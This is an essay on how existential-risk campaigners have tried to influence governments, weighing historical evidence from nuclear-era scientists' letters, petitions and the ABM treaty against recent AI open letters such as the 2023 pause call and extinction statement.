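# Existential risk advocacy: how campaigners have tried to influence governments, what has worked, and whether insiders should use illegitimate means

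## Who tries to influence governments over existential risk, and how can success be judged?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. An existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, but a conventional world war or a nuclear exchange confined to India and Pakistan would not. Extinction alone would make a poor definition, because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

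Bostrom counts a danger as a risk if people have reason to fear it given what they know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk, because decision-makers can only use their best current estimate. By this standard, advocates may be right to press a government over a danger that later turns out not to have been real, so the absence of a disaster does not show that they prevented one.

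Estimates of the danger differ widely. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He put the chance from artificial intelligence (AI) at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. William MacAskill, another philosopher in the same circle, suggested a total below one in a hundred. The legal scholar John Bliss reports both figures in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) and adds that researchers in the field think such numbers could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Ord's ranking, though uncertain, helps to explain why so much recent campaigning concerns AI.

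### Why governments may neglect the danger

A country that reduces an existential risk bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with every other country, including those that did nothing. Economists call such a benefit a global public good and expect countries to provide too little of it. Many of the people who would gain are not yet born and cannot vote. Bostrom adds that societies have learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by suffering them and then changing their habits. Nobody can learn from human extinction that way, so officials have to act on a forecast of something that has never happened.

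Ordinary psychology makes this harder. Bliss lists several known biases: people struggle to imagine what they have never seen, respond more to one identifiable victim than to millions of unnamed ones, and favour the present over the future. Politicians' working conditions add to the difficulty. Advocates told Bliss that lawmakers ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat", and that in politics the long term means a year from now. One advocate, whose job is to change policymakers' minds, guessed without survey evidence that 99.5 per cent of them do not seriously believe humanity could die out within a century.

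The policymakers may be right, since Bliss concedes that a government has little reason to spend money on a disaster that is unavoidable or has a tiny probability. Advocates usually reply that a catastrophe on this scale would kill people who are alive now, and that many precautions against it would also guard against smaller, more likely disasters. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on future generations. But if it is right, the advocates' influence is harder to measure, because the more reason a government already has to act, the more likely it is that it would have acted without them.

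### How the community grew

The existential-risk community is the loose network of researchers, campaign groups, funders and officials whose main aim is to reduce these risks. Its oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for AI, to speed up the arrival of AI that could match or exceed people at any mental task. By 2005 its staff had concluded that such a system might wipe humanity out, and they turned to preventing that.

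Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the 2002 paper appeared. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, partly to study existential risk, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. Cambridge also gained a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the community's ideas about AI to many more readers. The title refers to AI that far exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all mental tasks.

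Little of this early work targeted governments. Campos and Schiff describe a group that treated AI risk as a technical problem for researchers to solve, which left the public with little to do. They contrast this with the climate and animal-welfare movements, whose founders presented their causes as social problems from early on.

Donors began giving larger sums in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. The foundation Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk the next year and soon became the field's main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Many of its staff and grantees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Bliss gives a much higher figure, probably more than $10 billion, but it covers everything donors had committed to effective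 altruism, including global health and animal welfare. Relying on a few rich donors proved risky. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had pledged much of a fortune once valued at $29 billion to reducing existential risk, faced fraud charges by the end of 2022 and was later convicted.

The community has unusually close ties to the industry it worries about. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI, and Amodei then left to start Anthropic. All three companies became frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable AI models. Campos and Schiff borrow a comparison with environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives. They think these ties have given the community access but may also make funders reluctant to support anything too hostile to the companies.

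Existential risk campaigners turned to politics after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy. The Future of Life Institute published a call to pause AI development, and the Center for AI Safety persuaded the heads of leading AI companies to sign a one-sentence warning about extinction. PauseAI lists more than a dozen protests in about a year, starting in spring 2023. Other groups worked more quietly. ControlAI, for example, briefs lawmakers one at a time. As the community gained access to governments, critics began to question its democratic legitimacy.

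### How advocates choose their goals

Bliss has made the closest study of how people in this community decide what to ask governments for. Over three years, Bliss interviewed 53 advocates from more than a dozen organisations and attended over twenty conferences and workshops. The research centred on five months in 2021 and 2022 inside the Legal Priorities Project, a non-profit that students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020. Bliss sat in on 59 of its online meetings and read its internal documents.

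Unlike most campaigning lawyers, who start with a cause, these advocates claimed to choose theirs by asking how many people a problem affects and how badly, whether others already work on it, and whether effort would make a difference. The Legal Priorities Project, for example, first concentrated on engineered pandemics because its members thought lawsuits over unsafe laboratories might work, while AI seemed important but hard to influence. It moved to AI once legal and political openings appeared.

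The staff planned their strategy backwards. In one internal plan, they started from a future in which humanity's prospects were safe and asked what would have to come first. Policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. To achieve that, the organisation needed relationships with policymakers and colleagues in policy careers, which in turn required links with groups already doing the outreach. Members were supposed to compare the plan with doing nothing at each step. An internal report on litigation told them to consider the chance that the legislature or executive would take up the issue anyway. When the United Nations was preparing a declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything, and what else they could do with the time.

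Most of these advocates distrusted mass campaigning. They feared that slogans, anger and group loyalty would politicise the subject and make them less willing to doubt their own conclusions. Some admitted, however, that they played down their uncertainty with policymakers, who dislike hearing about it.

Bliss's study is good evidence of how these advocates reason, but it cannot show that their reasoning produces results. Bliss, bound by confidentiality, gives few details of the policy work in which the advocates are said to have taken a leading role. The fieldwork also centred on one small legal group and took place before the rush into politics that followed ChatGPT. Bliss discloses that they came to take part in the organisation's strategy discussions, agree that existential risk matters, and invited the people under study to comment on a draft.

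The advocates were least sure about whom they represent. Unlike a civil-rights lawyer, they cannot ask people who do not yet exist what they want, so some interviewees refused to say that they "represent" future generations. Values have changed so much over the centuries that guessing the preferences of distant descendants looks hopeless. The advocates therefore assumed only that future people will want to have their basic needs met and to keep their options open, and preventing extinction serves both aims.

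These assumptions don't determine how much people alive today should give up, or which of two policies is safer. One interviewee thought that deferring to the values of living people might be "almost irresponsible", given how badly people judge remote risks. Most disagreed and wanted to be accountable to living people as well. Some reminded themselves that the $5,000 spent on an event about the future might otherwise have saved a child's life. The advocates noticed that diplomats from poorer countries often resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because the proposals seemed to draw attention away from problems their own people already had.

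Advocates for future generations also end up assessing their own work, because the people they represent cannot complain, as a lawyer's clients can, about a win that changes nothing for them. This makes an outside standard more important.

### A ladder of outcomes

Campaigners use the word "success" for things as different as a newspaper headline and a safer world. The table separates five outcomes, each harder to reach than the one above it.

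| Outcome | What counts | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials, journalists or voters discuss the risk | Nobody with power has agreed to do anything |
| Public commitment | A minister, legislator or party promises on the record to act | The promise may lapse |
| Change in a law's text | Binding words enter a statute, regulation or treaty | Nobody may apply them |
| Enforcement | An authority inspects, forbids or fines, and conduct changes | The conduct may have had little to do with the danger |
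| Reduced risk | Catastrophe becomes less likely than it would have been | Nobody can observe this directly |

Campaigns do not always go through these steps in order. A well-placed adviser, for example, can change a bill that the public never hears about. Reaching one step also does not guarantee the next. Legal scholars have long criticised the "myth of rights", the belief that a victory on paper will change life by itself, and Bliss found that the existential-risk lawyers were alert to this mistake. They also valued indirect effects, since a lawsuit that fails in court may still educate the public or attract donors. Lawsuits can have these effects, but counting them lets an advocate describe almost any result as progress. Attention should count only as attention unless it led to something further.

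The last step is the one that matters, and the evidence for it is the weakest. An interviewee told Bliss that cutting the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 10 per cent would be a major win. But with or without the cut, the most likely outcome is that no catastrophe happens. Suppose an observer is initially 50 per cent confident that the cut took place, and the whole period then passes safely. That outcome was 90 per cent likely with the cut and 85 per cent likely without it, so the observer's confidence should rise only to about 51 per cent. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental groups can at least measure carbon emissions or water quality. People working on extreme AI risk must rely on indirect signs, and which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about the technology.

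People can disagree even about whether an action raised or lowered the risk. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and gained some say in how the company approached safety. Critics within the community believe the money helped OpenAI speed up AI development and so increased the danger. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant hardly changed the pace and may have made the company somewhat more cautious.

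### Why credit is hard to assign

Both sides of that dispute are arguing about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. The intervention's influence is the difference between the counterfactual and what actually happened. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant to work on a question that ten other teams are also pursuing. If another team would soon have found the same answer, the grant achieved far less than you would think from Alice's published results.

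In politics, it is harder to separate one campaign's effect from other influences. In the spring of 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, left Google and warned about the technology. Meanwhile, millions of people were trying ChatGPT, and newspapers were reporting its failures. Governments then paid more attention to AI. Any of these events could have contributed, but coming before a government's decision does not show that an event caused it.

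Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, and a campaign group that spent two years briefing members claims victory. But the health ministry had begun drafting the law before the group existed, both main parties had promised it, and the largest sellers wanted it because they already ran the checks and their cheaper rivals did not. A well-informed observer might put the chance of passage at 90 per cent without the campaign and 95 per cent with it, which would mean the group made the law five percentage points more likely. Now suppose the group also persuaded a committee to add surprise inspections, which no earlier draft contained and nobody else had requested. The group has a much stronger claim to credit for that clause.

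Outsiders can seldom reconstruct even this much. The people who know most about a campaign are usually those who ran it, and they have reason to overstate their influence because they must satisfy donors and encourage colleagues. Officials may prefer to present a decision as their own. Dated drafts, or testimony from an official with nothing to gain, are therefore better evidence than either side's account, though neither may be available when the advice was confidential.

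Failed attempts leave even less evidence. A group whose bill dies in committee may never write up the attempt, and a briefing that changed nobody's mind leaves nothing for a historian to find. If twenty groups try the same tactic and one law passes, the surviving record may include only the success, which would hide how rarely the tactic works.

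## What did scientists' campaigns on nuclear weapons achieve?

The nuclear campaigns are a better test of advocacy than most because they ended decades ago and historians have read many of the government papers. Scientists also tried most of the methods campaigners use today, from private letters and classified reports to petitions and meetings with colleagues from the rival power.

### The letter to Roosevelt

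German scientists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. By the following summer, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a bomb. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), Szilard and two fellow émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, first approached Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, because they wanted to keep uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. The plan grew into a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Einstein warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and asked the government to stay in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help pay for experiments.

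Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. According to OSTI's *Einstein letter*, a US government history, Roosevelt had been preoccupied with events in Europe, and Szilard's group thought the delay meant he didn't take the threat seriously. Roosevelt then set up a Uranium Committee and provided $6,000 for research (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Historians disagree about how much the letter achieved. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital, and Michael Stoff, writing for the history site Not Even Past, credits it with starting the steps that led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Alex Wellerstein argues on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it mattered less than people think. In another post there, he separates three decisions by Roosevelt, who created the exploratory committee in 1939, approved a larger pilot programme in late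 1941, and brought in the army to run full-scale production in mid-1942. By the time of the second decision, Britain's MAUD committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. There is therefore a strong case that the letter led to the first decision, but a much weaker case that it led to the two expensive ones that followed. Without it, the Americans might have started later, but they would probably still have had the British findings in 1941.

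Germany never came close to building a bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. The physicists' fear was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1939. But their proposal helped to create the weapon they feared, and by 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent its use.

### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

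Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had also joined the project out of fear of a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left the Los Alamos laboratory. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could hardly follow his example. His departure had no visible effect on the work.

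The scientists who stayed on the project tried to advise from within. On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory on what the government's advisers had concluded about the bomb. The briefing prompted a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Within days, a committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a classified report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and that only international control of atomic energy could prevent one. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Project officials were so angry that they inked out sentences even in the original, according to *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*.

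The seven wrote the report for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and the Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and Stimson may never have seen the report. Arms Control Wonk (2011) suggests instead that Stimson and his advisers found the recommendations unpersuasive. The committee's scientific panel, which included Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded on 16 June that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

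*Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) says Truman might have avoided the bombings if he had listened to the seven scientists. That is possible, but the seven gave their advice after the main recommendation, and equally eminent scientists had told the government the opposite.

Szilard tried again with a petition to Truman, dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. The 70 scientists who signed it argued that the country had begun work on the bomb as a defence against Germany, according to EBSCO's *A Petition to the President Regarding the Atomic Bomb*. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, where the army held it until 1 August. Truman never saw it, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima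 on 6 August.

The Franck committee correctly forecast an arms race. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949. After the war, scientists could argue in public, and they had more success. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large say over atomic research, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. But the scientists never got international control, which many of them wanted more than civilian control.

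### Pugwash, Pauling and the test ban

By 1955 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. That July, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto warning that a war fought with them might end the human race. Eleven eminent people signed it, nearly all of them scientists, including Einstein, who signed days before his death. The signatories asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle disputes peacefully. The governments went on building hydrogen bombs. The manifesto also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, which they could do without anyone's permission.

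In 1957, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, at a meeting paid for by the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the Russell-Einstein manifesto and chaired its launch, ran the Pugwash conferences that followed for many years and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, so Americans and Soviets could explore ideas without committing their governments. Some participants also advised those governments.

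In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the proposal in a letter to President John F. Kennedy that December. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground testing legal, so the stations weren't needed.

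The chemist Linus Pauling campaigned publicly against nuclear testing. Fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and Pauling argued that continued testing would cause birth defects and cancers around the world. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an international agreement to end testing. The three nuclear powers suspended their tests later that year, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On the day it took effect, the Nobel committee announced a peace prize for Pauling. Its chairman, Gunnar Jahn, conceded that the treaty was not Pauling's work, but doubted that it would have come so soon if no scientist had kept warning the authorities and the public of the danger.

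In *What History Can Teach* (2020), the historian James Cameron explains the 1963 test ban treaty with almost no mention of campaigners. Drawing on Marc Trachtenberg's work, he attributes the treaty to the superpowers' quarrel over Germany. The Soviets feared a West German bomb and put pressure on West Berlin to show it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev gave up confrontation, and a ban on atmospheric tests offered both sides a way out of the quarrel. Any country without nuclear weapons that signed the treaty would find them much harder to develop, so West Germany could stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

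The treaty's terms fit either account. It banned the kinds of test that spread the most fallout, as Pauling's supporters would expect, and made it harder for more countries to develop nuclear weapons, as Cameron would expect. The timing favours Cameron's account, since public alarm was already strong in 1958 but the treaty had to wait until Soviet policy changed. The campaign probably did more to make a ban popular, and to direct it at fallout, than to persuade the two leaders to negotiate. Fallout declined, but the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

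### How experts persuaded governments to limit missile defence

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up almost all defences against each other's missiles. Political scientists often use the treaty to show how experts influence governments. Haas (1992) set out the general theory in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on such experts. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

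Specialists gain influence when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem. The officials may not know what their country's interest is, so they ask specialists to explain the problem and what each choice would lead to. Those explanations help to shape what the officials want. If the specialists become established inside the bureaucracy, their view can outlast the original advice.

Strategists such as Thomas Schelling argued that a defence against missiles would make a country less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. This defence is nearly useless against a full attack. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles, the defence can stop the remaining 100. In a crisis, the owner might be tempted to attack, and the rival, fearing this, might fire first. Even in peacetime, the rival would want to build more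 missiles.

The argument reached McNamara, and by the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson was seeking a deal with Moscow. The Soviets at first saw nothing wrong with defending themselves. American scientists made the case to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in smaller meetings, and Moscow eventually agreed to negotiate. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, summarises the political scientist Emanuel Adler's conclusion that a group of American arms control experts turned technical knowledge into international policy.

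*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that only part of President Richard Nixon's administration accepted the experts' theory. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency did, but Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard did not. They thought American technology would eventually produce a superior defence, and they wanted twelve sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first phase, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard realised that Congress would not fund the whole system, so they began to favour strict limits that would hold the Soviets to the same low level.

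In 1970 it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites, and the two men changed their minds again. The Defense Department soon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The final treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one, but Pentagon officials and their allies kept the right to test and secured a clause permitting withdrawal. They saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until American politics changed.

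This is strong evidence that the experts did not simply persuade officials, because Laird and Packard's position depended on how much money was available, not on the experts' arguments. Cameron adds that much of the opposition in Congress came from anger over the Vietnam War, which had grown into a wider revolt against military spending. Nixon also needed a foreign-policy success before the 1972 election. He privately doubted the deal, but presented it to Congress using a popular version of Schelling's reasoning.

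The experts still deserve some of the credit. They had devised the idea of limiting defences years before Nixon needed it, and scientists helped create the opposition in Congress. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a widely read critique of missile defence in 1968, and others testified at Senate hearings. But many senators objected that the system would cost too much and wouldn't work, which was a different objection from Schelling's. This result is consistent with Haas's view that experts may influence the form of a policy while power still limits how far states follow them.

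The treaty lasted thirty years, but it is much harder to tell whether it reduced the risk of war. Its companion agreement capped missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. By 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers while the technology advanced rapidly. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The experts' theory implied that this would provoke a build-up, but that same year the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The think tank CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* attributes the quick agreement to lingering goodwill. Russia later presented several new missiles as its answer to the withdrawal.

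### The Nuclear Freeze

The largest of these campaigns relied more on mass support than on expertise. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed a freeze in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters took the proposal to town meetings and state ballots, and in June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the freeze. NATO began installing new American missiles in Europe that autumn, and voters re-elected President Ronald Reagan by a landslide the next year.

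The movement failed to get its freeze, but it may have helped to change Reagan's policy. Cameron thinks protests in America and Western Europe played a role in Reagan's turn towards talks with Moscow, though he kept modernising the arsenal. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to abolish all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had first proposed giving up such missiles in November 1981, weeks after huge demonstrations in European capitals, so the protesters can claim some credit for the offer, but less for the Soviets' acceptance, which came only after Gorbachev took power. Maurer points out that both leaders wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons in the long run, and calls the record of disarmament efforts mixed.

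### When do experts persuade?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked whether AI experts could repeat the ABM scientists' success. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses five conditions from Cross's review of the research. The table compares Belfield's judgements about AI with the missile-defence case.

| Experts are more persuasive when | Missile defence, 1960s to 1972 | AI, as Belfield saw it in 2020 |
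|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Nobody had fought a nuclear war between two armed powers, and Congress was arguing over the cost | The issue was new and prominent, though its novelty would fade |
| They have access to decision-makers and understand them | Officials who shared their views helped to negotiate | They could reach ministers and company heads |
| The policy field is coherent, with respected data, a technical subject and goals that suit existing institutions | Governments could count launchers, and the goal suited a strategy of deterrence | Data existed on bias and errors, but not on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
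| They act at an early or technical stage | They developed the theory before any large deployment | They had shaped the early debate, but its terms would harden |
| They are credible and more united than their rivals | They broadly agreed, but faced determined opponents in the Pentagon | They agreed on taking safety and ethics seriously, but less on military work |

The conditions also fit the failure of the Franck Report, whose signatories had the expertise but arrived late, lacked access and faced scientists who disagreed. But the conditions are only a rough guide, because Cross compiled them from other scholars' work, much of it on single cases, and nobody has counted how often experts met all five and still lost. In Cross's review, one condition is that experts do better on natural systems, such as the environment, than on social ones. Belfield changed "natural" to "technical", which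 makes the condition easier for AI to meet. Missile defence was itself partly a social question, since the danger depended on how leaders would behave when frightened.

Cross reports other doubts about the theory. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think it takes experts' access to government for granted. Krebs adds that experts may be pursuing their own interests. Other critics say experts end up bargaining like everyone else. Cross replies that experts' influence varies, and expects the most cohesive groups to have the most.

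Campaigners have nevertheless taken encouragement from the ABM case. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the scientists and strategists involved to effective altruists and concludes that expert communities can strongly influence powerful institutions. The comparison is weaker for a technology that private companies build. Governments ordered and owned the missiles, so Congress could hold back a defence system by refusing to pay for it. A company with willing investors doesn't need government money, so legislators would have to pass a law to restrain it, and the company could lobby against them. Such a law wouldn't need a rival power's consent, but it would leave foreign competitors free to continue.

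Many AI experts also work for the companies they might criticise, which makes their independence easier to doubt but gives them a different kind of power. Belfield argues that skilled staff can harm an employer that cannot easily replace them. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, and two months later Google said it would not renew the contract. The same year, employees discovered that Google was secretly planning a censored search engine for China. Two of them called opposing one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

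Belfield expected this power to depend on AI talent staying scarce and staff staying united. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly even after they left.

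## Do open letters and petitions change policy?

The signatories of an open letter address it to a government or a company but publish it for everyone to read. Szilard sent his petition through official channels, while Pauling presented his in public. AI campaigners have followed Pauling's example, publishing five prominent letters between 2015 and 2025.

An open letter can influence people who never study its argument. A minister who can't judge a claim about AI can still see how many specialists signed the letter. Specialists who privately share a worry may find it easier to voice once famous colleagues have done so. The Center for AI Safety had this in mind when it wrote, in the preamble to its 2023 statement, that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post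 announcing the statement, expressed the hope of bringing extinction further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without losing respect. Politicians who already want to act can also cite the letter to sceptical colleagues.

Letters may also recruit supporters. In *Can you make a difference when you sign an e-petition?*, the political scientist Leston-Bandeira (2019) calls petitions a hook for further action and thinks they are meaningless on their own. But warnings about extinction may not recruit people well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

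### What happens to most petitions

Official petition websites give a rough idea of the odds of success because they record failures too. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2019) examined all 10,950 petitions that the British site accepted between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 64 per cent attracted fewer than 100 signatures. Only 486 reached the 10,000 needed for a government response, and 65 reached the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate. The two largest called for a second referendum on leaving the European Union (4.15 million signatures) and for stopping Donald Trump's state visit (1.86 million). Britain held no second referendum, and Trump made the visit in 2019.

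Britain's earlier petition sites did no better. *Tweeting for the Cause* (2021) reports that 300 petitions qualified for a reply but never got one, and cites case studies in which officials rarely took any policy action. But in 2007, 1.8 million people signed a petition against charging drivers by the mile, and many observers thought it helped to reverse the policy, according to *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014).

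Anyone can start an online petition in a few minutes, whereas the organisers of the AI letters recruited eminent signatories before publication. The letters were therefore much more likely to be noticed than these figures suggest. But in Britain, even petitions with millions of signatures have often changed nothing.

### The letters of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published a letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of research questions. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. Within days, Elon Musk donated $10 million to fund this kind of research. Belfield also lists new organisations, including OpenAI in December 2015 and Berkeley's Centre for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. The conference, the letter and the donation involved many of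 the same people, so nobody can say what the letter added. Its request was easy to meet, since it asked researchers to do more research and a donor was ready to pay for it.

The Future of Life Institute's second letter, in July 2015, asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Belfield counts 4,500 AI and robotics researchers among its signatories. Governments had already agreed in late 2013 to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they had earlier used to ban blinding lasers. In December 2016 they replaced their informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts. Belfield thought in 2020 that the campaign's prospects resembled those of the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns at a similar stage, both of which ended in treaties. But according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling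 for a Pause* (2023), a page it updates with its news, ministers were still calling in September 2026 for negotiations to begin.

A letter with far fewer signatories got a quicker response. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with an arms company. The university soon said that it would not develop autonomous weapons. KAIST may have given up little, if it had never planned to develop them, but the signatories had leverage because they could withhold collaboration that the university wanted. The 4,500 had no such leverage over governments. Employees do have leverage over their employers, as with Project Maven and, less directly, the letter that AI laboratory staff published in 2024.

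### The call for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

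The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who advised on the text, signed it, as did Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the start, including the heads of two smaller AI companies. Later totals range from over 30,000 to over 50,000. The institute admitted that pranksters had added some false names before it tightened its checks.

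No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. The most direct official response came from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, which within days used the letter to press governments for something other than a pause: applying an ethical framework they had already adopted.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Most wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory, Peter Reiner, believed that the companies had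 slowed down but conceded that nobody could know.

The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows a weakness in the letter as evidence of expert agreement. The signatures showed that many specialists wanted more caution, but not that they supported the one measure the letter proposed. A sceptical official could discover this by asking a few of them.

The Future of Life Institute cited a precedent from biology. In 1974 a group of leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to defer certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, and a conference at Asilomar in California produced safety rules the next year. Those scientists were asking their own profession to stop work that its members controlled. But few people who signed the institute's 2023 letter could halt a large training run, and a company that stopped alone risked falling behind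 its rivals.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed at once. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta signed.

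The organisers gave up any specific demand, and so attracted signatories whom the pause letter could not have. Sam Altman of OpenAI could sign without delaying any model. But because the statement was only one sentence long, signatories could not later say that they rejected most of it. The company heads were also admitting something about their own products that might invite regulation, which made their signatures harder to dismiss than a critic's.

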